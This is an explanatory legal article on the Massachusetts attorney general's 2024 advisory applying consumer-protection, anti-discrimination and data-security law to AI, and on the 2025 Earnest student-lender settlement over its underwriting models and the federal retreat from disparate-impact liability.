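# The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2024 AI Advisory and Its Enforcement under Existing Law

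## The Massachusetts consumer-protection law and the attorney general's powers

In April 2024 Andrea Joy Campbell, the elected attorney general of Massachusetts, published an *Attorney General Advisory* on artificial intelligence. In it she told companies that develop, supply or use AI that the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws already apply to them. In July 2025 her office reached a $2.5 million settlement, *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, with a student lender over the models and practices the lender used to decide who got a loan and at what rate. Both documents are now part of the debate over whether states need new AI laws or can rely on existing ones.

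Both also rest mainly on the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act, Chapter 93A of the Massachusetts General Laws. The legislature passed the act's central provision in 1967, according to the SLIHCQ Database's *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 93A, § 2*. *Consumer Protection* (1969), a survey of that year's new laws, reported that consumers gained the right to sue under the act in November 1969.

### What the act forbids

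*Section 2*, passed by the Massachusetts General Court (the state legislature), bans unfair methods of competition and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce. Courts are to be guided by how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, and the federal courts interpret the matching ban in federal law. The act defines neither "unfair" nor "deceptive", and Massachusetts judges have supplied the meaning. MCLE's *Ch. 93A Rights and Remedies* (2022), a handbook for lawyers, cites decisions in which they treated the federal interpretations as a guide they need not strictly follow.

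A business practice can be unfair without being deceptive, because unfairness concerns how a business treats people, not just what it leads them to believe. The attorney general's pending suit over Instagram alleges both. One count alleges that Meta unfairly designed the platform to induce compulsive use by children, through features such as endless scrolling and frequent notifications. Another alleges that Meta deceived the public by calling the platform safe. In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, let the suit proceed. It held that a federal law shielding platforms from liability for their users' posts did not bar the claims at that stage. The court has not decided whether Meta violated Chapter 93A.

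For unfairness, Massachusetts courts use a test from *PMP Associates v. Globe Newspaper Co.*, a 1975 decision that borrowed federal wording from 1964. The Supreme Judicial Court restated it in *Klairmont v. Gainsboro Rest., Inc* (2013). A judge looks at:

- whether the practice falls within "at least the penumbra" of some established concept of unfairness, whether from common law, a statute or elsewhere;
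- whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous";
- whether consumers suffer substantial harm from it.

The answer depends heavily on the facts of each case. Carelessness alone does not meet the test.

The deception test asks whether a practice could reasonably lead a person to act differently from the way they otherwise would have. The Supreme Judicial Court explained how the test works in *Lori Aspinall & another vs. Philip Morris Companies, Inc., & another* (2004), a case about cigarettes sold as "light". The standard is objective, so courts consider the likely effect on the general public rather than one buyer's impression. Nobody has to prove that the buyer relied on the claim, or that the seller meant to deceive or knew the claim was false. A company that believed its own false advertising can therefore still lose, though its state of mind matters when a court considers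 penalties. Half-truths and literally true statements that leave out something important can also be deceptive.

This is a much lower bar than fraud, which requires a knowingly false statement of material fact, made to induce the victim to act, on which the victim justifiably relied. In *Peter Agnitti vs. Philip Morris USA Inc. & others* (2026), the trial judge had told jurors that they could find a Chapter 93A violation only if they also found the tobacco company liable for fraud or another traditional wrong. The Massachusetts Appeals Court held that this instruction wrongly narrowed the consumer-protection claim and ordered a new trial on that claim.

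The federal definition of deception has become somewhat narrower. Since 1984 the FTC has asked whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material to their choices. Defendants before the Massachusetts Appeals Court in 1999 argued that this change had outdated the attorney general's older wording, which covers any claim with a "capacity or tendency" to deceive. The court wrote that year, in a passage MCLE quotes, that Massachusetts courts "need not adopt Federal interpretations in their entirety".

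### Why the act names no technologies

Chapter 93A sets a general standard of conduct for business and does not list forbidden products or methods. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2023) points out in its guide that the act has only eleven sections. Regulations and thousands of court decisions supply the detail. In *Nei v. Burley*, a 1983 case that the attorney general quotes in the advisory, the Supreme Judicial Court called the act a "flexible set of guidelines" meant "to grow and change with the times."

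The regulations are equally broad. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *940 CMR 3.00* (2014), the general rules under the act in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations (CMR), defines "product" to include tangible and intangible goods as well as services. That definition already covers software and loans. The drawback is that a company cannot look up in the statute whether a particular model or data source is lawful. It has to work this out from the standard, the regulations and earlier cases, most of which concern things like cigarettes, leases and car repairs.

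### From regulation to settlement

The attorney general's first power is to write rules. Section 2 lets the office issue regulations that interpret the ban, as long as they do not conflict with the FTC's rules and decisions or with federal court rulings on the matching federal law. In March 2025 the office released *940 CMR 38.00* (2025), which requires businesses to disclose the total price of a product clearly, and the rule took effect that September, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. In *LimoLiner, Inc. v. Dattco, Inc*, a dispute over vehicle repairs, the federal appeals court for the First Circuit treated a breach of regulations issued under Chapter 93A as a violation in itself. An advisory does not have the legal force of a regulation, because it is only the attorney general's reading of the law, and a court can disagree with it.

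The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 6* allows the attorney general to take testimony under oath and examine relevant documents of any kind whenever the office believes that someone has broken or is breaking the act. The office does not need a judge's permission first. Lawyers call the main investigative tool a civil investigative demand, although *Section 6* uses the words "notice" and "demand". The office must give at least ten days' notice, name the law it suspects the recipient of breaking, and describe the documents it wants with reasonable precision. It cannot demand privileged material or anything else that a court subpoena could not reach.

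A company that objects can ask the superior court to narrow the demand, set it aside or allow more time. It must do so by the date fixed in the notice or within twenty-one days after service, whichever comes first. Otherwise it must comply, a duty set out in Counsel Stack's *Massachusetts § 7* (2026). The office must keep what it receives confidential unless the company consents or a court orders disclosure, but it may use the material in its own court filings. For an automated system, this investigative power may matter as much as any penalty, since outsiders rarely see a lender's model, its training data or the staff messages about it. The attorney general used section 6 to investigate Earnest.

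If the office decides to sue, it proceeds under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4*. The attorney general needs reason to believe that a person is breaking section 2, or is about to, and that a case would serve the public interest. Except when seeking an emergency restraining order, the office must give the target at least five days' warning and a chance to talk. The court can then do several things:

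- issue an injunction, an order to stop the practice;
- order the defendant to give back money or property it obtained from people who suffered a measurable loss;
- impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, if the defendant knew or should have known that it was breaking the act;
- make that defendant pay the reasonable costs of the investigation and lawsuit, including attorneys' fees.

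Anyone who breaks the injunction faces a further penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. These amounts come from the legislature's text as of June 2026.

The penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and section 4 gives no rule for counting them. If each loan application were a separate violation, 400 applications would carry a maximum penalty of $2 million. The knowledge requirement also matters, which is presumably why the Earnest settlement repeats "knew or should have known" after every group of allegations.

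Many cases never get that far. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5*, the attorney general may accept an assurance of discontinuance instead of suing. In this written agreement, which must be filed with the superior court in Suffolk County, the company promises to stop or change the practice. The company may also agree to pay investigation costs, compensate buyers, or put money in escrow while a case is pending. Section 5 doesn't require a trial or a judge's finding of wrongdoing. Earnest signed such an assurance while denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

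The attorney general may at any time reopen a matter closed by an assurance for further proceedings in the public interest. If the company breaks its promise and the office sues, evidence of the breach is prima facie evidence that the company violated section 2, which is enough to establish the violation unless the company rebuts it. A broken assurance does not automatically trigger the $10,000 penalty, which by its wording applies to violations of injunctions and orders that a court has issued under section 4.

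Private suits follow different rules. *Section 9* usually requires an injured consumer to send a demand letter thirty days before suing. The consumer can recover actual damages or $25, whichever is more, plus attorneys' fees, with double or triple damages for willful violations. Businesses that lose money through another firm's conduct sue under *Section 11*, which covers only conduct that took place "primarily and substantially" within the state.

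### How other laws come in

The attorney general's regulation 940 CMR 3.16 greatly extends the reach of Chapter 93A. Under it, an act or practice violates section 2 if it is oppressive or unconscionable, or if a seller fails to disclose a fact that might have dissuaded the buyer. So does breaking a Massachusetts law that protects public health, safety or welfare and is meant to protect consumers, or breaking a federal consumer-protection statute such as the Consumer Credit Protection Act. That act includes the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, so a violation of federal lending law can be the basis for a state consumer-protection case.

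Read literally, the regulation would make every breach of a protective law a breach of Chapter 93A. The Supreme Judicial Court rejected that reading in *Klairmont*. The owners of a Boston bar had built its cellar stairs without a permit in the early 1980s and rebuilt them the same way in 1998. The stairs had no light over them, no landing at the top, and strips of vinyl where the building code required a door. In 2007 a student fell down them and later died.

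The court held that a building-code violation breaches Chapter 93A only if the conduct behind it was unfair or deceptive and took place in trade or commerce. The court said very few code violations would qualify, but this one did because the owners had knowingly ignored the code for more than twenty years to save money, in a place where they served alcohol to paying customers. The same limit applies when the attorney general uses this regulation to enforce the state's anti-discrimination law through Chapter 93A. Proving that a company broke that law is a large part of the case, but the office must still show that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

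### Chapters 151B and 93H

Chapter 151B, the state's anti-discrimination law, applies to those who act in particular settings, chiefly employment, housing and credit. In *Lopez v. Commonwealth*, a 2012 decision cited in the advisory, the Supreme Judicial Court held that the law forbids not only deliberate bias but also practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation." This theory, called disparate impact, is the obvious one to use against a model that isn't given an applicant's race but still disadvantages one group. The Massachusetts Commission Against Discrimination, a state agency, handles complaints. Section 9 of the chapter makes the agency's procedure exclusive while it is pending, though the law also allows civil suits. The attorney general has a second route through Chapter 93A, although the advisory says only that a violation of Chapter 151B "may" also be an unfair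 or deceptive practice.

Chapter 93H, the data-security law, applies to anyone, in any line of business, who owns, licenses or stores personal information about Massachusetts residents, such as a name together with a Social Security number or a financial account number. They must protect the information under detailed state regulations and give notice when a breach occurs. *Section 6* of Chapter 93H lets the attorney general sue violators under section 4 of Chapter 93A, the consumer-protection act, without relying on 940 CMR 3.16.

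## What the April 2024 advisory says

Massachusetts Attorney General Campbell issued the four-page advisory on April 16, 2024. In it, she sets out what she thinks existing law requires of companies that make, sell or use AI.

Campbell acknowledges in a footnote that AI has no settled definition. She uses the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It covers any machine-based system that, given human-defined objectives, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." She also includes generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and "algorithmic decision-making systems" in general. The term therefore probably covers traditional credit-scoring formulas as well as chatbots. The exact boundary matters little, though, because Chapter 93A applies to a lender's conduct whether or not the lender uses AI.

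The advisory addresses "developers, suppliers, and users" but defines none of these terms. "Users" evidently means businesses and other organizations that use AI, since Campbell discusses consumers separately, as the people exposed to it.

Campbell's central argument is that Chapter 93A still binds companies that market, sell or use AI, whatever its "novelty, complexity and claimed inscrutability". She observes that developers promise accurate and fair systems while also calling them a "black box", and keep selling them despite knowing their shortfalls. Admitting that a system is a black box could hurt a company in court, because civil penalties under Chapter 93A depend on what the defendant knew or should have known.

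### The six listed practices

Campbell lists six practices as unfair or deceptive and cites a regulation for each, sometimes with a court decision. The regulations all come from 940 CMR 3.00, her office's general consumer-protection rules. (Her opening paragraph also mentions 940 CMR 5.00. Those are the motor-vehicle rules, and she never returns to them.)

**False advertising.** A supplier may not create a false impression of an AI system's quality, value or usability, for example by claiming a function the system lacks. Under the Massachusetts Attorney General's rule 3.02(2), a seller who uses deception to secure the first contact with a buyer violates the rule even if the seller later corrects the deception.

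**Defective or unusable systems.** Campbell writes that suppliers must ensure that an AI system "performs as intended", though her legal support is weaker here. The rule she cites, 3.02(4)(d), concerns bait-and-switch selling, in which a seller advertises one product to sell the customer another. Under the rule, delivering a defective product is one sign that the original sale was not in good faith, but there is no general ban on defective products.

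The case she cites, *American Shooting Sports Council v. Attorney General*, a 1999 decision about handgun regulations, gives her more support. The Supreme Judicial Court considered a product's failure to meet fundamental performance standards particularly unfair or deceptive when the average user cannot detect the hidden dangers or "latent performance inadequacies", or when warnings cannot adequately deal with them. That reasoning applies well to AI, since few buyers can inspect a model.

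**Misrepresented reliability or safety.** Rule 3.05(1) bans claims, and omissions, that tend to deceive buyers in any material respect. Campbell's first example is a company that presents a system as fully automated when people do some of the work. She then names several claims that are misrepresentations if nobody has tested and verified them:

- the system is as accurate as a human;
- it is more capable than a human at a particular function;
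- it is superior to products without AI;
- it is free from bias;
- bad actors cannot put it to malicious use;
- it complies with state and federal law.

The rule itself does not mention testing. Campbell presumably reasons that buyers take such a claim to mean somebody has checked. If a court agreed, her office could challenge a "free from bias" advertisement by demanding the vendor's test results and finding none, without first proving that the system was biased.

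**Breach of warranty.** A system must be fit for its ordinary purpose and for any special purpose the supplier knows the buyer has in mind. Campbell gives the example of a system that works in testing but is not robust enough for real use. This failure is common when real data differ from the data developers used to build and test a model. She cites rule 3.08(2), on broken warranties, and *Maillet v. ATF-Davidson Co.*, a 1990 decision in which the Supreme Judicial Court wrote that a breach of warranty "generally" violates Chapter 93A.

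The Attorney General does not mention a later limit on rule 3.08(2), set in *Knapp Shoes, Inc. v. Sylvania Shoe Manufacturing Corp* (1994), a case about defective shoes that a manufacturer had supplied to another company. The court held that the rule does not apply when one business sues another under section 11 of the act, so the buyer has to show unfairness or deception on general principles. This exception could matter a lot for AI because vendors sell so much of it to other businesses.

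**Deepfakes, voice cloning and fraudulent chatbots.** This item covers anyone who misrepresents audio or video of a person to trick somebody into a business transaction or handing over personal information. Campbell again relies on rule 3.05(1) and also cites a 2023 FTC blog post on AI deception. A fake recording of a political candidate would fall outside the item unless the deceiver also sought a business transaction or personal information.

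**Breach of other protective laws.** Finally, Campbell says that breaking Massachusetts laws that protect public health, safety or welfare is unfair or deceptive. She quotes rule 3.16(3) but omits its last words, which limit it to laws "intended to provide the consumers of this Commonwealth protection". She also does not mention *Klairmont*, the case about the bar's cellar stairs, in which the Supreme Judicial Court refused to treat every such breach as a violation of Chapter 93A.

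### Discrimination, personal data and credit

Campbell writes that Chapter 151B prohibits developers, suppliers and users from deploying technology that discriminates on the basis of a legally protected characteristic. This includes a system that "relies on or uses discriminatory inputs and that produces discriminatory results". The office's press release, which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2024) reposted, has "and/or" in place of "and". The press release's wording is closer to the law, because a disparate-impact claim rests on results and does not require discriminatory inputs. The advisory itself later covers systems with the "purpose or effect" of disadvantaging a group.

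Campbell supports this with a quotation from *Lopez v. Commonwealth* (2012). Black and Hispanic police officers had sued a state agency over a multiple-choice exam that the agency designed and towns used to choose sergeants. They alleged that the exam ranked minority candidates lower for promotion and did not predict job performance. The Supreme Judicial Court allowed one of their claims to proceed. After a trial, a state judge found in 2022 that the exam discriminated, as Maatman, Riley and Tsonis report in *Massachusetts State Court Rules In Class Action That A Multiple-Choice Promotional Test*. The exam resembles a hiring algorithm in that one organization built it and others used it to make decisions.

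The short passage on personal data applies the security and breach-notification duties of Chapter 93H to developers, suppliers and users of AI. Although the advisory's full title refers to "Data Privacy Laws", Campbell cites no law that would require a company to get consent before training a model on someone's data.

Campbell also reminds lenders that when they reject an application, federal law requires them to send an adverse action notice with accurate and specific reasons, even if they used an AI model. She cites Circular 2023-03 from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

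### An invented example

Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and advertises it as "free from bias". The vendor has never compared the scores of different racial groups. A hospital buys the tool and interviews only applicants who score above 70. After a year, the hospital discovers that Black applicants pass this cutoff at half the rate of white applicants, although nobody gave the tool any applicant's race.

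On Campbell's reading, the vendor was exposed to liability from its first advertisement, which made an untested claim about bias. If the tool was also poor at identifying good candidates, the vendor might have broken a warranty. If either company stores applicants' Social Security numbers, it must protect them under Chapter 93H.

The hospital's main problem is Chapter 151B. Good intentions are no defense to a disparate-impact claim, so the hospital's belief in the advertisement probably would not help it. The parties would argue in court over whether the scores were reasonably related to job performance.

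The vendor's own liability for discrimination is harder to establish than the advisory suggests. In *Lopez*, the court dismissed the claim that treated the testing agency as an employer, because the agency did not control the towns' promotions closely enough. It also dismissed a claim of aiding and abetting, which requires a shared intent to discriminate. It allowed only the claim of "interference" with the officers' rights to proceed. That claim requires proof that the defendant knew its criteria had a significant disparate impact and were not reasonably related to job performance. Justice Cordy, dissenting in part, would have also required proof of discriminatory intent.

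The vendor's failure to test the tool makes its advertisement deceptive under the advisory but, perversely, not knowing how the tool performs helps the vendor against a discrimination claim. This changes if the hospital sends the vendor its figures and the vendor keeps selling the tool unchanged.

Campbell does not say which of the two companies should test for bias, or how far an employer can rely on a vendor's assurances. It is also unclear how much her regulations protect a business customer like the hospital. In *Limoliner, Inc. v. Dattco, Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Judicial Court noted disagreement over whether the general rules in 940 CMR 3.00 cover business buyers. The hospital could still invoke the act's own ban on deception, which has protected businesses since 1972.

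The rejected applicants are in a different position, because they bought nothing from the vendor. Nine months before the advisory, a federal judge in Massachusetts considered a similar relationship in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, in which rental applicants sued a tenant-screening company. She let claims under the federal Fair Housing Act go ahead but dismissed those under Chapter 93A. Campbell does not discuss the case or address whether turning down a job applicant is "trade or commerce", which Chapter 93A requires.

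Her office came closer to an answer in a July 31, 2026, letter to the FTC that 20 other attorneys general joined. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that a hiring tool that automatically rejects qualified people for belonging to a protected class "could be deemed unfair or deceptive" if a company offers it as a lawful screening service. That would place the consumer-protection duty on the seller, though by writing "could" the office did not commit to this reading.

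The advisory warns that it does not cover every law that may apply. If the hospital used AI to analyze video interviews, it might have to consider a 1986 state law against lie detectors in hiring. Chambers' *Bridging Innovation and Accountability* (2026), by lawyers at Sidley Austin, describes such a case, in which an applicant sued CVS over an AI video interview that allegedly assessed honesty from facial expressions and voice. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in February 2024, and the parties later settled. More recent decisions have suggested that an employer must actually use the tool to judge honesty for the law to apply.

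### How much weight it carries

The advisory lacks the force of a regulation, and its wording is inconsistent. Campbell introduces the six practices with "It is unfair or deceptive to", while the press release that NCLC reposted says the same six "may be considered" unfair and deceptive. Within the advisory, she writes that breaking protective state laws *is* unfair or deceptive but that violating Chapter 151B *may* be, and she cites the same rule, 3.16(3), for both. After *Klairmont*, "may" is the safer word in each place, and the use of "is" does not reliably indicate stronger legal authority. For example, the advisory uses "is" for the defective-product item, which rests partly on a bait-and-switch rule.

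Law firms commented more on the advisory's novelty than on its content. Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024) described it as the first time a state attorney general had given businesses guidance on using AI. Pierce Atwood's *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence* also called Campbell the first, and she told a Boston radio program much the same, according to GBH's *Mass AG plans to go after AI scammers* (2024). Sheppard Mullin's National Law Review article *Massachusetts AG Says Consumer Protection, Civil Rights, and Data Privacy Laws Apply* called the advisory a helpful clarification but said "There is not much surprising here," because the federal government had already raised many of the same issues.

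These assessments are compatible. An advisory that claims only to restate the law should not be surprising, and it is useful in practice because it shows companies where the attorney general is likely to look. It also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know existing laws covered its software.

Campbell wrote that she expected to amend or expand the advisory as AI and the law developed. She appears not to have done so, since the Attorney General's Office still cited the original version of April 16, 2024 in its July 2026 letter.

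### The federal sources since 2024

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the federal documents behind the advisory. Campbell had taken only definitions from the order, so its revocation doesn't remove any of the legal duties she lists.

The CFPB withdrew Circular 2023-03 on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It was one of 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew that day. According to NCLC, the agency did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions, and its general reason was a policy of not issuing guidance. Lenders must still give specific reasons for a denial because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires it, but they no longer have the agency's explanation of how that requirement applies to complicated models.

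A second change that month affects who can enforce the duty. Campbell cites a section of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Act as giving states power to enforce certain federal laws. The CFPB rescinded its interpretive rule on that power, according to the headline of Reg Report's *CFPB rescinds interpretive rule on states enforcement of CFPA* (2025). The statute remains, but states that rely on it can no longer cite the agency's rule in support. Massachusetts can still use Chapter 93A instead, under its own rule 3.16(4).

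The FTC is the more serious complication, because Massachusetts courts look to it for guidance. Campbell relied on a 2022 FTC report and two 2023 blog posts, none of them binding, for the view that misleading claims about AI break federal law. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their products. But it objected to the FTC's suggestions that adjusting a model to comply with anti-discrimination law might deceive consumers, and that federal law might preempt, or displace, state AI laws. The office argued that only Congress or the courts can decide the preemption question.

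If the FTC adopts the statement, a company sued under Chapter 93A could cite it as the federal interpretation that the act requires judges to consider. Massachusetts judges have departed from federal interpretations before, and the proposal would not repeal Chapter 151B. But the Attorney General's office could no longer assume, as it did in 2024, that the federal agencies supported its position.

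## The 2025 settlement with Earnest Operations

Campbell announced the settlement with Earnest on July 10, 2025, almost fifteen months after the advisory. The company mainly makes private student loans and refinances existing ones by replacing them with a new loan on different terms. It also made personal loans from 2014 to 2020.

The details here come from the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that settled the case. The description of Earnest's lending below is based on the attorney general's allegations in paragraphs 23 to 63. Earnest denies those allegations in paragraph 7 and also denies breaking any state or federal law.

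### What the attorney general alleged

According to paragraphs 25 to 27, Earnest's automated process generally had three stages, called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included knockout rules, fixed criteria that reject an application automatically. Earnest's models gave applicants a score that recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The company used different models at different times.

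In paragraphs 28 to 33, Campbell's office alleges that until 2018 underwriters, the employees who assessed applications, could override the applicant's score on both approval and price. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve exceptions, but in practice underwriters used their own discretion. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, give someone with a job at a top law firm a lower rate than the score indicated. In internal messages, staff were sometimes unsure whether to approve an application and discussed individual underwriters' biases. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

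The allegation about race concerns the refinancing model, which until September 13, 2017 gave each applicant a subscore for their school's cohort default rate, the average rate at which the school's former students default on their loans. In paragraph 41 the office alleges that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, affecting both approval rates and loan terms. The office does not explain why, but the likely reason is that Black and Hispanic applicants more often attended schools with high default rates. The measure also reflects how other people repaid their loans, although refinancing applicants usually have repayment records of their own.

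Until June 30, 2023, Earnest automatically rejected non-citizens who did not have at least a green card. According to paragraph 46, it applied this rule at the prescreen stage, before considering whether the person could repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination based on national origin but does not list immigration status. That is presumably why the office alleges only that the rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin. This is weaker than its claim about default rates, where it alleges an actual disparity.

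Paragraphs 51 to 55 cover the adverse action notices that Earnest sent to rejected applicants. Earnest's employees chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out some educational variables, even though the models used default rates, school rank and degree type. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked a different one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had rejected the applicant, without any insight into how the underwriting model had reached its decision.

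The broadest allegation, in paragraphs 56 to 63, is that Earnest used its models without taking reasonable measures against discrimination. It did not test them for disparate impact, and it did not check the underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. A company policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met Earnest's fair-lending policy, but the officer never received a written certification.

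The office also objects to Earnest's model for new student loans, which the company began offering in 2019. It alleges that Earnest designed the model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model built this way predicts whom the company would have approved rather than who will repay. Underwriters lost their freedom to override scores in 2018, but the new model could have preserved any unjustified preferences in their earlier decisions.

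### A rejected applicant, with invented numbers

Two people apply to refinance $40,000 of student debt. Both earn $70,000 and have the same credit history, and each gets 62 points for these facts. The lender then adds 12 points for the applicant's school, minus one point for each percentage point of the school's default rate. It approves anyone who scores at least 65. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

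The first applicant's school has a default rate of 2%, so she gets 10 more points, scores 72 and receives the loan. The second applicant's school has a default rate of 12%. He gets no extra points, scores 62, and the lender rejects him.

An employee now has to tell the rejected applicant why. The menu lists "insufficient income", "too much debt" and "limited credit history", but nothing about schools, so the employee selects "insufficient income", even though the first applicant got the loan with the same income. The rejected applicant might spend a year trying to earn more, with no reason to suspect that his school's default rate counted against him.

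The calculation did not use either applicant's race. A racial disparity would show up only across many applications. If 30 of every 100 Black applicants and 10 of every 100 white applicants had attended schools like his, Black applicants would be three times as likely to get no points for their school.

The assurance gives no approval rates by race, differences in interest rates or count of the people affected for Earnest. It also does not state whether the cohort default rate helped predict who would default. This matters because Regulation B then allowed a lender to defend a practice that had a disparate impact if the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The document therefore does not show how large the disparity was or how well Earnest could have defended itself in court.

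### What Earnest agreed to

Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million within 30 days after the assurance was filed in court. Paragraph 65 lets the attorney general decide how to use the money, including whether to pay any of it to consumers.

Most of the other terms, in paragraphs 67 to 82, concern how Earnest runs its models. The company must:

- set up an internal oversight team and let anyone at Earnest report concerns about algorithmic bias to it without repercussions;
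- carry out fair-lending tests of its underwriting models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint;
- keep an inventory of its models, including their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
- use interpretable credit models, whose results a person can trace to particular inputs, and make sure denial notices give accurate reasons;
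- keep the cohort default rate and school rank out of all current and future models;
- drop the green-card rule, if it is still in use, and not build it into any new model;
- not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.

The last item is a little odd, since none of the allegations mentions social media. Underwriters may still override scores, as long as Earnest trains them, controls the overrides and documents their decisions.

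The agreement sets no limit on how large a disparity a model may produce. It requires Earnest to ensure that its models comply with the law, but does not expressly require the company to look for a less discriminatory model when a test finds a problem.

Earnest had 180 days from the court filing to review its compliance, then 90 days to correct any problems and another 60 to report to the attorney general. If the filing date was July 10, 2025, the first report was due by early June 2026. Earnest must then report annually for three years, and the attorney general's office can ask for raw data about Massachusetts consumers. The agreement does not require anyone to publish the reports.

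The press release makes some of these changes sound more recent than they were. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's office writes that Earnest "will also discontinue" the default-rate variable and the green-card rule. According to the office's account in the assurance, Earnest stopped using the variable in its refinancing model in 2017 and dropped the rule in 2023.

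Campbell settled with Earnest without suing, and no court ruled on the merits. *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) wrongly says in its summary that she "sued", perhaps because the assurance has a superior court heading with a space for a case number. In paragraph 6, her office accepts the agreement "in lieu of litigation". The office gave up its own civil claims over the alleged conduct, but under paragraph 91 this release does not bind anyone else, so a rejected applicant, another state or a federal agency could still sue, although time limits may block claims over the older loans.

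### The legal basis

Campbell's office divides its allegations into five groups. All of them rest on Chapter 93A, but three get there partly through federal lending law.

| Alleged conduct | Paragraphs | Alleged breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Alleged to be unfair or deceptive in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overriding scores | 28–35 | No | Yes |
| Use of the cohort default rate | 36–44 | Yes | Yes |
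| Green-card rule | 45–50 | Yes | Yes |
| Inaccurate denial reasons | 51–55 | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to test and other missing safeguards | 56–63 | No | Yes |

For the three federal claims, the office probably relied on 940 CMR 3.16(4), its rule on breaches of federal consumer-protection law, although the assurance does not cite it. The assurance also does not mention Chapter 151B or Chapter 93H, both of which the advisory had discussed. The office may have left out Chapter 151B because Regulation B expressly recognized disparate impact in lending at the time, which made federal law the easier route.

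The failure-to-test claim goes furthest, because it treats missing safeguards as unlawful without requiring proof that a particular model discriminated. It still depends somewhat on lending law, since paragraph 56 starts from Earnest's duty to obey fair-lending laws "such as ECOA" (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act). Paragraph 61 adds that Earnest's advertising mentioned its underwriting technology, and that consumers reasonably expected the company to use this technology legally. This resembles the advisory's warning about untested claims, but the office does not allege that Earnest advertised its models as fair.

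The case involves AI only in a broad sense. Earnest's early refinancing model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose. The assurance calls it an "Artificial Intelligence Model" because it defines the term to include any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated loan decisions. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), an article for the law firm Hudson Cook, nonetheless presents the case as an attack on AI underwriting under existing statutes.

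The practices with stated end dates ended before the April 2024 advisory, so Campbell was applying the law to conduct the advisory could not have influenced. The office gives no end date for the inaccurate notices or the lack of testing.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal part of this approach was already under threat when the settlement was announced. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026), the order required federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include such liability. But the order did not require the states to do anything, and Regulation B still recognized disparate impact that July.

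The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, changed that. The agency deleted the regulation's reference to an "effects test" and added a sentence saying the act does not provide for one. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. Campbell's office did not allege that Earnest chose the cohort default rate with that intent.

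The CFPB's main argument is about wording. The federal employment law bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The US Supreme Court has relied on phrases like these to allow disparate-impact claims. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans only discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB does not read that phrase as referring to effects.

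Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the same words to describe disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, three years before Congress passed the act. They also cite a Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB gives such reports little weight when the statute lacks the necessary language.

State attorneys general and consumer groups told the CFPB that disparate-impact claims are especially important for automated credit models, because intentional discrimination is hard to prove. The agency answered that disparate-impact liability may burden AI developers and users and make it harder to use AI to expand access to credit. It also worries that lenders will take race into account to even out their results.

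Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows disparate-impact claims. By the agency's own count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, D.C., as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced that case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for NCLC, one of the organizations representing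 the plaintiffs.

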